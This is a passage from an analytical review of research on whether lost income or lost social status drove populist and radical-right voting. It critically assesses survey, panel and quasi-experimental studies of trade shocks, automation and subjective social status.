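This does not refute Mutz, who argued that people felt more threatened in 2016, not that the feeling had a stronger effect on their votes. An unchanged effect can still shift votes if the feeling becomes more common. But the model treats rises and falls in social dominance alike, so some of the association may come from people who became less supportive of hierarchy and warmed to Clinton. Morgan concluded that the estimates do not show whether rising social dominance made anyone prefer Trump to Romney. At most, they support the small effect Mutz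 calculated, about 1 percentage point.

### Whether views on trade and China measure status

Since trade accounted for most of the effect in Mutz's estimates, the dispute is largely about why people oppose trade. Fiorina (2024), discussing the exchange, remarks that "one woman's cultural variable may be another man's economic variable".

Mutz relies on earlier research showing that people's industry and skills do little to predict their opinions on trade. Their opinions depend much more on how they think trade affects the country, how superior they consider the country, and how they regard other racial groups. Morgan replies that Trump presented trade and China as threats to working-class jobs, and that voters who noticed his position would very likely have noticed the reason he gave for it. The wording of the China question supports him, since it offered a choice between seeing China as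 an investment opportunity and as a threat to "our jobs and security". Someone who chose the threat might have been thinking of either jobs or security.

Neither classification is convincing. If a person's own job does not predict their view of trade, the view probably isn't narrow self-interest, but it need not be about status either. A retired teacher may oppose trade because factories are closing across the state, which is an economic concern even though the losses are not her own. Mutz's evidence that people judge trade by its effect on the country fits this motive at least as well as it fits wounded national pride.

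The narrower definition of status loss requires people to believe that others respect them less or soon will. Neither opposing a trade agreement nor wanting some groups to dominate others shows this belief. The questions about discrimination against whites, Christians and men come closer, but Mutz asked them only in the single survey, where people may have adopted the belief because they already supported Trump. None of her measures covers the standing of an occupation, which automation would threaten. Her study is therefore weak evidence for premise 3, though it is evidence against the idea that a recent fall in household income drew people to Trump.

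### The evidence that economic shocks cause populism

The best evidence for the income-loss thesis comes from quasi-experiments, which compare people or places that suffered economic losses for reasons unrelated to their politics with others that did not. Researchers argue that these losses fell almost at random, even though they did not assign them. In a typical study of import competition, researchers check whether populists gained more votes in regions that happened to specialise in goods that China later began to export cheaply.

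Quasi-experiments avoid the difficulty in the invented example because they do not need to hold standing constant. If the design works, it gives the total effect of the loss, the 11 percentage points, but not how much of that effect is due to lost standing.

*Does economic hardship really explain populism?*, in the newsletter Stats and Society, discusses a systematic review of 36 studies of economic insecurity. All 36 reported at least one result in which greater insecurity increased populism. Of their 144 main estimates, 96 were positive and statistically significant, 41 showed no significant effect, and 7 were significant in the opposite direction. The results were less consistent for the two causes that researchers had studied most. For import exposure, 28 of 47 estimates were positive and significant, and for labour-market insecurity, 24 of 42 were, compared with 44 of 55 for all other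 causes combined.

Counting estimates in this way is crude. A small study can miss a real effect, and some studies supplied as many as ten estimates while others supplied one. Journals also tend to publish striking results, which makes the average too high. The reviewers converted each estimate into a partial correlation, a measure that runs from −1 to 1:

r = t / √(t² + n − 1)

Here *t* is the estimate divided by its standard error (a measure of its uncertainty), and *n* is the number of observations. The mean was 0.058. Without publication bias, imprecise studies should scatter evenly around the same value as precise ones, but the imprecise studies reported larger effects. The reviewers used this pattern to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find, and got 0.016. That is still distinguishable from zero but less than a third of the raw mean, and neither number converts directly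 into votes.

Several of the studies estimate that economic shocks explain about a third of the recent rise in populism. The newsletter infers that other causes, such as cultural anxiety, explain the rest, but this doesn't follow if the shocks caused some of that anxiety. In the invented example, pay accounts for all 11 points and standing for 8 of the same 11, so the shares need not add up to 100%. Six of the 36 studies found that cultural reactions linked economic loss to populism. In a survey experiment by Rhodes-Purdy and colleagues, economic decline made people angry, which increased their discontent about culture and, in turn, populism.

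Austerity (cuts to public spending and benefits, or tax rises) and sudden increases in the cost of foreign-currency debt were among the more consistent causes of populism in the review. These results are especially useful for the income-loss thesis because both shocks can take people's money without taking away their occupations. When the local currency fell, for example, an Eastern European family with a foreign-currency loan had to pay more each month, but the parents kept the same jobs. If such losses increase support for populists, as they appear to, a loss of occupational standing cannot be necessary for the backlash. However, some people may have felt humiliated by debt or taken a benefit cut as a sign of contempt, and the review covers only a handful of estimates for each cause.

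People's own reports of economic hardship also consistently predicted populism. According to the newsletter, these reports may partly reflect a gloomy mood that people pick up from the media. But its evidence mostly concerns beliefs about the national economy, and even by its own account, people have a fairly clear idea of their own finances.

Walter (2021), in *The Backlash Against Globalization*, was more sceptical, judging the evidence mixed on whether people directly hurt by globalisation were more likely to vote against it. The two conclusions are compatible, because many of the quasi-experiments compare regions rather than individuals. When a factory closes, shopkeepers lose customers, homeowners worry about house prices, and employees elsewhere fear losing their jobs. All of them may vote differently without having lost a job. Their reasons could be economic insecurity or a feeling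 that nobody respects their town any more, and a regional comparison cannot distinguish between the two.

### Layoffs and race

In her reply to Morgan, Mutz objected to explanations based on hardship alone because Black Americans and other minorities had recovered less from the recession than whites, yet did not turn to Trump. Baccini and Weymouth (2021) offer an answer. They linked manufacturing layoffs in each American county to votes in the presidential elections of 2008, 2012 and 2016. In places with more layoffs, support for Republican challengers rose more among white voters than among voters of colour, especially in 2016. Voters also punished Democratic incumbents more when the laid-off workers were white, even though workers of colour had lost a disproportionate share of the jobs.

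Baccini and Weymouth argue that some white voters regard their group as dominant and see deindustrialisation as a threat to that position. In this account, layoffs start the reaction and racial identity determines its direction. Race is therefore a moderator, which changes the effect of a loss, whereas standing in the invented example was a mediator. The distinction matters for policy because preventing the layoffs might prevent the backlash even if status explains its form.

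But voters of colour had other reasons not to choose Trump. Many were long-standing Democrats, and Morgan suggests that Trump's nativism put off working-class minorities who might have liked his economic promises. The different responses therefore show that the same economic loss can lead to different votes, but not that white voters were defending their status.

Baccini and Weymouth looked for signs of the motive in survey answers. Whites in counties with more layoffs were more pessimistic about the country's direction and about people's chances of moving up in life, while respondents of colour in those counties were not. Neither question was about respect, and anyone who lives among closed factories has good economic reasons to doubt that they will get ahead. But the local economy alone cannot explain why only white respondents were more pessimistic, since respondents of colour lived among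 the same factories.

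## Whether workers' standing has fallen and whether the fall moves votes

Right-wing populist parties won less than 2% of the vote in European national elections in 1980 and more than 12% by 2016, according to Gidron and Hall. If lost standing caused this rise, workers' standing should have fallen over roughly the same period. Low standing today would not be enough evidence of a fall, because workers' standing may have been just as low in 1980.

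### Less educated men in twelve countries

Gidron and Hall measured standing with the ladder question, the only measure they found that surveys had repeated across countries and decades. They took men aged 30 to 65 with no more than a secondary education (only white men in the United States) and compared their average answer with the national average. Between about 1990 and 2014, these men's relative status fell in ten of the twelve countries. Some of the sharpest drops came after 2009.

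Women with the same education gained on these men in all twelve countries. At the start of the period, the women placed themselves lower than the men did in nine of them. By 2014, the women placed themselves higher than the men did in Germany, Austria, Poland and the United States.

Gidron and Hall suggest two reasons for the decline in the men's status. Secure, well-paid jobs for people with few qualifications had become scarcer. In France, for example, the share of workers with permanent contracts fell from 95% in 1982 to 86% in 2012. Skill and enterprise had also begun to carry more prestige than hard work in mainstream culture. The evidence for this cultural change is rough, partly because it includes counts of how often phrases such as "hard work" appear in English-language books. Gidron and Hall did not test whether either change lowered the men's status, and automation is only one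 possible reason good jobs became scarcer.

### Why later studies found no general fall

Oesch and Vigna (2021), in *A Decline in the Social Status of the Working Class?*, reached a different conclusion from the same series of surveys. They analysed every available round from 1987 to 2017 in eight countries, grouping people aged 20 to 60 mainly by occupation. Unskilled workers placed themselves lowest in the 1990s and still did in the 2010s. The gap between them and the upper-middle class of managers and professionals widened clearly in Hungary and slightly in Britain. In the United States it narrowed, even though the share of national income going to the poorer half of adults had dropped from 18% to 13%. Results for men alone, and for people with little schooling, were also mostly flat.

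The two pairs of researchers disagree partly because they compare workers with different people. Gidron and Hall compare them with the national average, which can rise just because more people get degrees. Suppose graduates always place themselves at 7 and everyone else at 5. If 20% of people have degrees, the national average is 5.4 and non-graduates are at 93% of it. If 40% have degrees, the average is 5.8 and non-graduates are at 86%. Non-graduates' relative status has fallen, although they place themselves no lower and are still only two rungs below graduates. If status is a strict ranking, however, they really have fallen, because more people are now above them.

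The spread of higher education also changes who is left without a degree. Many of the less educated men of 1990 would probably have gone to university had they been born later, and such men tend to rate their own social status higher than other men without degrees do. The average rating among men without degrees can therefore fall even if no individual's status does.

Gidron and Hall also compare only the first and last surveys for their main result, so unusual answers in either year could look like a trend. Oesch and Vigna used up to 18 survey rounds per country and smoothed out short-term fluctuations, although they had only five rounds for Britain.

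Oesch and Vigna give too little weight to their results for skilled workers, a class that includes craftsmen and office clerks and therefore many people in routine jobs. The gap between skilled workers and the upper-middle class widened in Hungary and Poland, and in some later years in Germany, Norway and Sweden. In the last three countries the change was at most 2.8 points on a 100-point scale, which Oesch and Vigna consider small. But the gap itself was only 9 to 12 points, so a 2.8-point change is about a quarter of it.

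Nolan and Weisstanner, in *Rising income inequality and the relative decline in subjective social status*, chose Germany and the United States because a decline was especially likely there. Between 1980 and 2018, working-class status did not fall in absolute terms in either country, but in Germany it fell relative to other classes. They also found large differences within the working class in both countries, so some workers may have lost status while others gained it, leaving the average stable. But Oesch and Vigna found few signs that workers' answers were spreading further apart.

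Together, the three studies give little reason to think that workers generally rate their own place in society lower than they used to. Some groups have fallen behind others, but which groups and by how much depend on the country and the comparison.

The ladder may also be bad at detecting the kind of loss that matters here. Oesch and Vigna point out that people tend to compare themselves with family, friends and colleagues. If a whole occupation loses esteem, its members may keep giving the same answer because their colleagues have slipped too. Answers did change when workers had a fixed point of comparison, their father's job. Unskilled workers in Britain, Germany, Hungary, Switzerland and the United States rated the status of their own job less favourably against their father's in 2009 than in the 1990s. However, these estimates are imprecise, and workers interviewed later may simply have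 had fathers with better jobs.

Oesch and Vigna conclude that the rise of the radical right probably needs another explanation. They suggest that social democratic parties lost workers' votes by moving towards the centre on economic policy, or that whole towns and regions have lost standing. Their results are a serious problem for the claim that radical-right parties grew because workers' average status fell, but are compatible with the claim that workers' status was low all along and began to affect votes once a party appealed to it.

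### Low status and the populist-right vote

People who place themselves lower on the social ladder are more likely to vote for the populist right. Gidron and Hall showed this with a 2009 survey of voters in 15 countries, holding occupation, education, income and employment constant. They put the predicted probability of such a vote at around 6% for people of medium-high status and around 11% for people of medium-low status.

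That difference is too large to match the paper's results table. In the model with all the controls, each step up the ladder lowers the probability by 0.4 percentage points, so even the nine steps from bottom to top lower it by only 3.6 points, and a move across the middle cannot lower it by 5. The larger estimate may come from another version of the model, but the smaller one is the safer guide to what status adds after controls.

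Occupation was more strongly associated with the vote. Routine workers were 4.7 percentage points more likely to vote for the populist right than social and cultural professionals, a group that includes teachers, even when they had the same income and placed themselves on the same rung. Income and unemployment had no clear association with the vote. This gives some support to the view that standing matters more than money, but occupation affects both standing and income, so holding it constant may hide part of the effect of each.

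All of this evidence concerns people with low status, whose status may never have been higher. To see whether a fall in status also goes with populist voting, Gidron and Hall compared four groups in each of four countries: all men, all women, less educated men and less educated women. Groups whose relative status had fallen further since the late 1980s or early 1990s tended to vote more for the populist right in 2014. But the correlation was only −0.26, and one at least that strong would arise by chance about a third of the time. Gidron and Hall call this evidence "at best suggestive".

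### Past decline and expected decline

National surveys in Finland in 2018 and 2020 asked people how their status had changed over the previous five years and how they expected it to change over the next five. People who expected a decline were more likely to support the radical-right Finns Party than people who expected an improvement. With income, education and political ideology held constant, the difference was 6.3 percentage points in 2018, from a baseline of about 12%, and 11.3 points in 2020, from a baseline of about 19%. People who said their status had already declined were not clearly more likely to support the party than those who said it had improved.

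In 2018, past decline was most common in the poorest quarter of households, while expected decline was most common in the second-richest quarter. The Finnish results therefore fit the idea that people turn to the radical right to protect a position they still have. They also match Abou-Chadi's finding on unemployment risk in the Equitable Growth essay.

But a person who expects to lose status probably expects to lose income too, and the Finnish analysis held only current income constant. The results are evidence that expected losses matter more than past ones, but they do not show whether people fear losing status or income.

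### Doing worse than one's parents

Five years may be too short for people to notice a change in their standing. Many people judge how they have done by comparing themselves with their parents. *The janus-faced nature of radical voting* (Bolet, 2023) uses a 2017 survey of 28 European countries that asked respondents to make this comparison. About 22% put themselves lower than their parents, 44% level with them and 35% higher. Those who put themselves lower were about 3 percentage points more likely to be on the radical right and about 2 points more likely to be on the radical left, although the result for the left was somewhat uncertain in the main model.

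The survey did not ask how people voted. Bolet instead counted anyone who placed themselves from 7 to 10 on a ten-point left-right scale as radical right. That group is a quarter of respondents and must include many ordinary conservatives. Its members tended to have higher incomes and to oppose redistribution, which is not the usual profile of a worker displaced by a machine. Bolet attributes this pattern to self-employed people and small business owners, who are an important part of the radical right's support, and reports similar results in a separate analysis of party choice. Even so, the 3-point difference does not measure how many votes a radical-right party gains.

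Doing worse than one's parents was associated with being on the right only among people who did not think immigration was good for their country. A sense of decline may therefore make people receptive to radical politics without determining which kind they choose.

Kurer and van Staalduinen (2022), in *Disappointed Expectations*, reached a similar conclusion about Germany without relying on people's own sense of decline. They used household panel data on respondents and their parents to predict the status each person could have expected from their father's occupation, education and other background. They then subtracted this prediction from the status the person had reached. A professor's son who works in a warehouse would have a large negative score, even if he was content.

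Kurer and van Staalduinen report that Germans who had fallen short of expectations were more likely to abstain or vote for a radical party, and less likely to support a mainstream one. Young writes in *As Voters Feel Left Behind, the Far-Right Becomes More Appealing*, a summary of the research, that the link with far-right voting was much stronger among men than among women. Disappointed voters tended to choose the radical left if they had a university education and the radical right if they did not.

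These results fit poorly with the idea that lost income moves people to the left and lost status moves them to the right. Graduates and manual workers who end up lower than their upbringing led them to expect tend to vote for opposite parties. Their education, or the beliefs and social circles that come with it, seems to influence which way they go. Like the occupational comparison by Jacobs and Kayser, the German measure does not separate esteem from pay.

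### The belief that life was better 25 years ago

*Populist voters feel a sense of loss that is reshaping democracies* (Gest, 2025) describes a survey in which nearly 20,000 people in 19 European countries rated their finances, political power and social status today and 25 years ago. Gest and his co-authors call the gap between the past and present ratings nostalgic deprivation. In Western Europe, people with the highest possible score were 57 percentage points more likely to vote for a populist party than people with the lowest. In Eastern Europe, the difference was 17 points.

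These numbers are much larger than the others, but they compare two extremes, and few people are likely to be at either. They cover populists of the left as well as the right. The score also adds together losses of money, power and status, so even an association this strong could come largely from people who feel poorer.

The results for each kind of loss do not support the status-loss thesis. Voters on the right were more likely to feel that they had lost political power, and those on the left that they had lost respect. If lost respect were the main reason people turn to the radical right, the pattern should be reversed. People in rural areas, whom accounts of populism often describe as feeling looked down on, were less likely than others to report a loss of social status.

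Gest also found that many people who felt worse off socially or politically were not suffering personal hardship. The feeling was common even in Poland and Slovakia, where living standards have risen greatly since the end of communism. This suggests that people can feel they have lost out without material hardship. But ratings of the past depend on memory, and Oesch and Vigna warn that people often remember the past as better than it was. Someone who now rates their status 25 years ago at 8 might have answered 6 at the time.

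### Whether falling behind in income is a loss of status

Ciccolini avoided the problem of memory by using income data, and found that across 23 elections the populist radical right did better among groups whose incomes had fallen behind those of others. Ciccolini interpreted this as a response to lost status.

Workers can fall behind other classes even while their own incomes rise. In *The Myth of the Middle Class Squeeze*, Moawad and Oesch (2024) compared classes in six Western countries between 1980 and 2020. In France, Germany and the United States, the real disposable incomes of working-class households grew by less than 0.5% a year, while those of middle-class households grew by 1% or more. Over 40 years, these rates would leave working-class households at most 22% better off and middle-class households at least 49% better off.

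Ciccolini's finding is therefore a problem for the income-loss thesis if that thesis is only about falling pay. A broader version could accommodate it, because workers who fall behind may lose out in the housing market and have reason to worry about the future. Moawad and Oesch also found that working-class people, unlike middle-class people, could no longer count on doing better than their parents, and a person can resent this for purely material reasons.

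The finding supports the status-loss thesis only if falling behind in income lowers people's sense of how much others respect them. The long-run trends show little sign of this. In the United States, workers' incomes grew more slowly than middle-class incomes, but the gap between the two groups' positions on the ladder narrowed. Germany fits better, since Nolan and Weisstanner found a relative decline in working-class status there. Unless the ladder failed to capture a widespread loss of respect, relative income and felt status do not move together reliably enough to use one as a measure of the other.

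Ciccolini's finding is best read as evidence that relative income matters in its own right. For compensation policy, this puts it closer to the income side of the dispute, because a government can use taxes and benefits to keep one group's income from falling behind. Those measures would not help if people wanted to earn the money themselves, but the study's data on incomes and votes cannot show whether they do.

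### Whether populist parties teach their supporters to feel disrespected

Survey respondents who say that people like them have lost respect may have learned to say so from a party they already supported. Gidron and Hall think this is unlikely. They argue that many things affect people's sense of their status, that party messages are probably a minor influence, and that populist parties tend to raise their supporters' status by offering them recognition.

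This defence works better for the ladder than for questions about decline. A party that promises to restore the dignity of ordinary people may well make its supporters feel more important, but it also has to convince them that they have lost something. In one experiment, a populist speech made people more nostalgic about both their own past and their group's than a pluralist speech did. Nostalgia is not the same as feeling disrespected, and the effect of a single speech may not last, but the experiment shows that a political message can produce part of the feeling that surveys of decline detect.

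Gest's results also suggest that political events influence these feelings. Nostalgic deprivation was less closely linked to populist voting in countries where populists governed, and Gest reports that supporters tend to feel less deprived once their party is in power. An election is unlikely to have changed their jobs or wages much, but they may have good reason to feel better respected when a government that claims to speak for them takes office. In that case, the change in their answers reflects a real gain in status.

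The long-run trends limit how much influence the parties can have had. If the parties had persuaded many workers that they ranked low in society, workers' average position on the ladder should have fallen as the parties grew. Oesch and Vigna found that it mostly stayed level. The parties might have lowered their supporters' sense of their own status without moving the average much, since most workers vote for other parties. They may also have changed people's beliefs about the past, which the ladder question does not measure.

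Some measures avoid this problem. No party can change what a voter's father did for a living, and supporting a populist does not make a whole occupational group's income grow more slowly. The associations that Kurer and van Staalduinen found in Germany, and Ciccolini across 23 elections, therefore can't result from party messages, although other differences between voters could still explain them. But neither measure shows whether people feel less respected. Researchers usually survey people about such feelings after they have chosen a party.

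## How automation changes votes: workers who stay, leave or gain

Some studies compare how people or places vote when they are more or less exposed to automation. This approach largely avoids the risk that voters learned their complaints from a party, because a voter's choice of party does not affect how many robots the car industry buys.

### Measuring a person's exposure to robots

The obvious way to measure exposure is by a person's current job, but this misses people whom automation has already pushed out. Someone who would once have worked in a car plant may now drive a delivery van, and a measure based on current jobs would show little sign of what robots did to that person. Anelli and colleagues therefore estimated which job each person would probably have held before the robots arrived, using age, gender, education and past employment patterns in the person's region. Their measure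 combines three elements, roughly as follows:

exposure = (p<sub>1</sub>a<sub>1</sub> + p<sub>2</sub>a<sub>2</sub> + …) × R

Here p is the probability that the person would have held each occupation, a is how easily machines can do that occupation's work, and R is the pace at which the country is adding robots. As an invented example, suppose a man with little schooling in a car-making region would have had a 50% chance of assembly work (a = 0.8) and a 50% chance of driving (a = 0.4), so the sum in brackets is 0.6. A woman with a degree in the same region might have had a 10% chance of assembly work and a 90% chance of teaching (a = 0.1), which gives a sum of 0.17. Each new robot in the country therefore counts about three and a half times as much for him as for her.

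A country's firms may also buy robots for reasons connected with its politics, such as a wave of strikes or a subsidy. Anelli and colleagues therefore used robot adoption in other countries as an instrument, which is a variable that affects the outcome only by changing the supposed cause. If carmakers in Italy, Germany and Sweden all install welding robots in the same years, the reason is probably that robots have become cheaper or better, rather than anything in Italian politics. The analysis then uses only the part of Italian adoption that adoption elsewhere predicts. This method fails if foreign robots affect Italian votes in some other way. For example, they might make German cars cheaper, so that Italian factories lose orders. The estimated effect of robots in Italy would then include an effect of trade.

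People more exposed to automation were more likely to support the radical right. The 2019 version of the study found no gain for left-wing parties and, if anything, a loss for the mainstream left. According to PsyPost, the 2021 version found that exposure also raised support for the radical left, but had a significantly stronger effect on support for the radical right. More exposed people were also less likely to have a permanent contract.

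Stanig told PsyPost that they were also more likely to perceive threats to their social status. This is some of the most direct evidence for premise 1, that automation threatens workers' standing. But exposure also made people feel worse off economically, so the result doesn't show that the threat to standing is separate from the threat to pay. Stanig thinks it is unproductive to choose between economic distress and culture as explanations.

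The measure has two limitations. Less educated men in industrial regions tend to score highest, so anything else that turned these men to the right while robots were spreading could look like an effect of robots. Anelli and colleagues reduced this risk by controlling for globalisation, nativism and cultural traditionalism. The measure also gives the same exposure score to workers who kept their jobs, workers who lost them and young people who never got a job, if their backgrounds match. Someone who never got a factory job has not lost its wage or the respect that went with it, though they may have expected both.

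### American counties and Austrian regions

*Political Machinery* measures exposure to robots by place. It takes the growth in robots per thousand workers in each American industry between 2011 and 2015 and weights it by the industry's share of local employment. It then compares this exposure with the change in the Republican share of the two-party vote between 2012 and 2016 in 3,108 counties. The table shows the estimated gain for Trump, in percentage points, for each extra robot per thousand workers. Each row adds controls to those in the row above.

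| Held constant | Ordinary regression | Instrument: 1980 industries, US robots | Instrument: 1980 industries, European robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.0 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| Local labour market and population | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Industry, trade, offshoring and routine jobs | 1.2 | 1.9 | 4.5 |
| Differences between states | 0.5 | 1.3 | 6.8 |

The instrument based on 1980 industries and American robots keeps recent local problems from affecting the estimate through the mix of local jobs. But because it uses American robot adoption, the estimate may also reflect other problems in the American industries that bought the most robots. Using European adoption instead should solve this. However, European adoption predicts American exposure poorly after controlling for industry, and the 6.8 in the bottom row is so uncertain that the true effect could be zero.

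The best-known claim in *Political Machinery* is that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and therefore the presidency, if exposure to robots had barely increased before the election. This calculation uses the estimate of 1.3, and even then Clinton wins Pennsylvania by only a hundredth of a percentage point. If the ordinary estimate of 0.5 is right, the shifts are about 40% as large, and Trump loses Michigan but keeps the other two states and wins the election. The evidence that robots helped Trump is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they decided the election.

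*The decline of manufacturing employment and the rise of the far-right* (Bekhtiar, 2025) covers 158 Austrian commuting zones (areas within which people travel to work) over eight national elections. Bekhtiar used industry trends elsewhere in Europe as an instrument and estimated that the decline of manufacturing employment explains about 32% of the rise in the far-right vote between 1995 and 2019. Trade and robots contributed about equally. A comparison with earlier research suggests that immigration contributed slightly more than the manufacturing decline.

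The Austrian figures show why it is hard to classify lost jobs as a loss of income or of standing. Between 1975 and 2020, the share of the population working in manufacturing fell from 16.9% to 10.8%, but the share in work of any kind rose from 56.8% to 66.1%. The manufacturing jobs that disappeared may have brought both better pay and more respect than the jobs that replaced them. Unemployment also rose, so some Austrians will have worried about having a job at all. Neither the Austrian nor the American study can identify which residents changed their votes.

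### Automation risk and financial strain

If hardship were the main reason for the backlash, people who were both at risk from automation and short of money should be the most likely to turn to the radical right. Researchers can test this with the European Social Survey, in which people report whether they are living comfortably on their household income, coping, finding it difficult or finding it very difficult. Researchers combined three rounds of the survey in 11 Western European countries with an estimate of each occupation's risk of automation, from 0 to 1.

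Overall, a rise in automation risk from 0 to 0.6 was associated with a rise of about 4 percentage points in the probability of voting for the radical right and a fall of 16 points in the probability of voting for the main right-wing parties. Among people who were coping or comfortable financially, higher risk was associated with more support for the radical right. Among people in financial difficulty, the estimated association was negative but too uncertain to show a decline. As risk rose, people who found it very difficult to live on their income became less likely to vote for the main left-wing parties and tended to abstain.

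These results suggest that the radical right appeals to people who still have something to lose. The association was only slightly stronger for people who were coping than for people who were comfortable, so the appeal is not specific to those who are just about managing. Each person was surveyed only once, so the data cannot show whether anyone changed their vote when their risk rose. People who are coping could also lose income, and a family that can pay its bills but has no savings has good reason to fear automation even if it doesn't care about status.

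### Workers who stay in routine jobs and workers who leave

Kurer's study of Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom comes closest to comparing workers who fear decline with workers who experience it. It uses panel data on when workers leave routine work and which parties they support. A routine worker can stay, move to a better or worse job, or become unemployed. Because most British routine workers stay and few become unemployed, the views of those who stay matter far more in elections than the views of those who lose their jobs, unless job loss has an enormous effect on how people vote.

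Comparing these groups directly would be misleading, because the workers who leave may have already differed from the others. To account for this, Kurer used inverse probability weighting, the technique used to estimate marginal structural models. For example, suppose that 50 routine workers are in failing factories and 50 are in safe ones, and that those in failing factories are more drawn to the populist right whether they leave or not.

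| | Number who stay | Populist support among them | Number who leave | Populist support among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing factories | 10 | 40% | 40 | 30% |
| Safe factories | 40 | 20% | 10 | 10% |

In both failing and safe factories, leavers are 10 percentage points less likely than stayers to support populists. Yet overall support is 26% among leavers and 24% among stayers, because most leavers come from failing factories, where support is higher. Weighting corrects this by giving more weight to workers whose choice to stay or leave was less common in their type of factory. Only 1 in 5 workers in failing factories stayed, so each stayer there counts as 5 people, while each stayer in a safe factory counts as 1.25. After leavers are weighted in the same way, support is 30% among stayers and 20% among leavers, which gives the true 10-point difference.

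Weighting is especially useful over several years, because a worker's income this year may be the result of an earlier job change and also a reason for the next one. An ordinary regression that held income constant would remove part of the effect of the earlier change, as in the example of the pay cut. Weighting accounts for income without removing that effect. But it can correct only for differences that the survey recorded, so an unrecorded trait, such as a restless temperament that makes people change both jobs and parties, could still distort the result.

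In an early version of the study, presented in 2017, Kurer reported that support for conservative and right-wing populist parties fades once people leave routine jobs, "for the better or the worse". This contradicts the simplest versions of both the income-loss and status-loss theses, under which workers who moved to worse jobs should have been the angriest, since they had lost income and presumably status too.

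Workers who moved down may have stayed just as angry but stopped voting, as people in financial difficulty often did in the European survey. They may also no longer have worked with colleagues who encouraged their political views. Some of the support that faded was not backlash, because a vote for an ordinary conservative party is usually a vote for the establishment. However, Kurer found that the connection with perceived decline was strongest for right-wing populists.

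### Whether stayers fear for their status or their income

Fear of losing either status or income can explain Kurer's result. A clerk who sees software take over more of the office's work each year might worry that people respect the job less, or might worry about paying the mortgage. Both worries could ease if the clerk found a better job. They could also ease if the clerk became a carer, because the loss of status would already have happened and the new job, though worse paid, would be harder to automate.

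Kurer's descriptions of the cause could refer to either status loss or income loss. The 2017 version refers to "fear of social decline", but the published article refers to "relative economic decline", which is closer to relative income than to esteem and resembles the loss of income rank that Ciccolini measured.

Studies have found direct evidence that automation makes workers feel insecure. *Automation, workers' skills and job satisfaction*, a study of Norway, links the arrival of industrial robots in a local labour market to workers' fear that machines will replace them. González-Rostani (2022), in *Automation, Culture, and Vote Choice*, found that Europeans in more automatable occupations worried more about losing their jobs and about finding new ones. In Switzerland, routine workers were well aware that machines could take over their work.

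The best argument for the status explanation is that these fears seem large compared with the danger. Few British routine workers lost their jobs, and on average their earnings rose. However, some did worse than average, and people can reasonably fear an unlikely event if it would ruin them. A worker who loses a job at 50 might never find another at the same pay.

Comparing stayers whose jobs are safe with stayers whose jobs are not would help to separate the fear of losing income from the fear of losing status. Suppose two clerks do the same declining work, but one has a guaranteed post until retirement next year and the other has a temporary contract. If both are equally drawn to the radical right, insecurity about income is a poor explanation. Until someone makes this comparison, the voting of stayers is good evidence that expected losses matter more than past ones, but weak evidence for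 premise 3, that lost standing matters more than lost income.

Kurer concluded in 2017 that the decline of routine work would not necessarily help right-wing populists in the long run, because the number of threatened workers shrinks as people leave routine jobs. AI may increase that number again by threatening people in jobs that used to be safe.

### Workers who gain from digital technology

Voting research has mostly studied workers who could lose from automation, but new technology also raises many people's pay. Gallego, Kurer and Schöll followed 61,071 people in the United Kingdom between 1997 and 2017 in *Neither Left Behind nor Superstar* (2022). They measured digitalisation by the value of computers, software and communications equipment per employee in each person's industry. Their fixed-effects model compares each person only with themselves at other times in the same industry.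 They also used investment in the same industries in the United States as an instrument to rule out influences specific to Britain.

An extra £1,000 of digital equipment per worker raised a graduate's net pay by about £0.40 an hour, or £768 a year. It lowered the pay of a worker with no qualifications by £0.16 an hour, or £312 a year, and made such workers 0.24 percentage points more likely to be unemployed at the next interview. People with degrees or other higher qualifications, 39% of the sample in 2015, gained pay without a greater risk of unemployment. People with A-levels, the exams that British pupils take at about 18, also gained pay but faced a slightly higher risk. Those whose education ended with the exams taken at 16, about a fifth of the population, neither gained nor lost pay. The clear losers were people with few or no qualifications, who made up another fifth.

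Workers who benefited became more content with the existing order and moved towards whichever party was in government. For each extra £1,000 of equipment, highly educated workers became about 0.6 percentage points more likely to support the Conservatives, and graduates became 0.64 points more likely to vote. Less educated workers moved away from the Conservatives, and Gallego and colleagues report some evidence that unskilled workers moved towards right-wing populists.

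These changes are small, but they fit the income-loss thesis well. The people whose pay rose supported the mainstream, and those drawn to populists came from the group whose pay suffered. People in this group had not lost their jobs or left their industries, so in this sense they too were stayers. The finding weakens the idea that stayers typically lose only standing, though their pay fell relative to what they could otherwise have expected, not necessarily from one year to the next.

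The workers whose education ended at 16 would provide a sharper test. Digitalisation did not change their pay, but graduates in the same industries pulled further ahead of them. If they moved towards populists as much as workers with no qualifications did, falling behind would matter even without a loss of pay. That would support the status-loss thesis, although resentment at the growing income gap could also explain it.

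### Hostility to immigrants and pessimism as links

Several accounts of the backlash hold that automation changes votes by making people hostile to outsiders or nostalgic for the past. González-Rostani tested this with survey data from 13 Western European countries. She mainly measured exposure by the estimated probability that computers could take over a person's occupation, which runs from 0 for recreational therapists to 1 for telemarketers. From the bottom of this scale to the top, the predicted probability of supporting the radical right rose from less than 1% to 18%, and turnout fell from 91% to 65%. Few people are at either extreme, so most differences between voters will be much smaller.

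People in the most exposed occupations rated the effects of immigration about 2 points lower on an 11-point scale than people in the least exposed. The difference could reflect the kinds of people who do these jobs, though González-Rostani controlled for education, age and other characteristics. She got similar results with Anelli and colleagues' measure, which does not depend on a person's current job. An experiment by Gamez-Djokic and Waytz, which Anelli and colleagues describe, provides better evidence of cause and effect. Participants choosing whom to lay off proposed dismissing more immigrants when the reason was new labour-saving technology than when it was a general restructuring.

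González-Rostani then estimated how much of the association between automation and radical-right support passes through these attitudes. The total association was about 15 percentage points, and hostility to immigrants accounted for about 3.5 of them. She describes this share as about 30%, but 3.5 out of 15 is 23%. Nostalgia accounted for between 1 and 1.6 points, depending on the question. Confounders such as party messages could distort these shares.

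The two questions about nostalgia were whether it was hard to be hopeful about the future of the world and whether life was getting worse for most people in the country. Neither was about the past, so someone who expects machines to destroy jobs could agree with both without longing for earlier times. Hostility to immigrants does not measure lost standing either, since people may see immigrants as competitors for scarce work. González-Rostani thinks that exposed workers have good reason to feel threatened by a shortage of jobs. Her results help explain why the radical right benefits, but they do not show whether the hostility begins with a threat to status or to income.

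The two attitudes together explained less than half of the association. Some of the rest may reflect fear for jobs and wages, a loss of trust in the established parties, or how politicians campaign in places that automation affects.

### How politicians respond to robots

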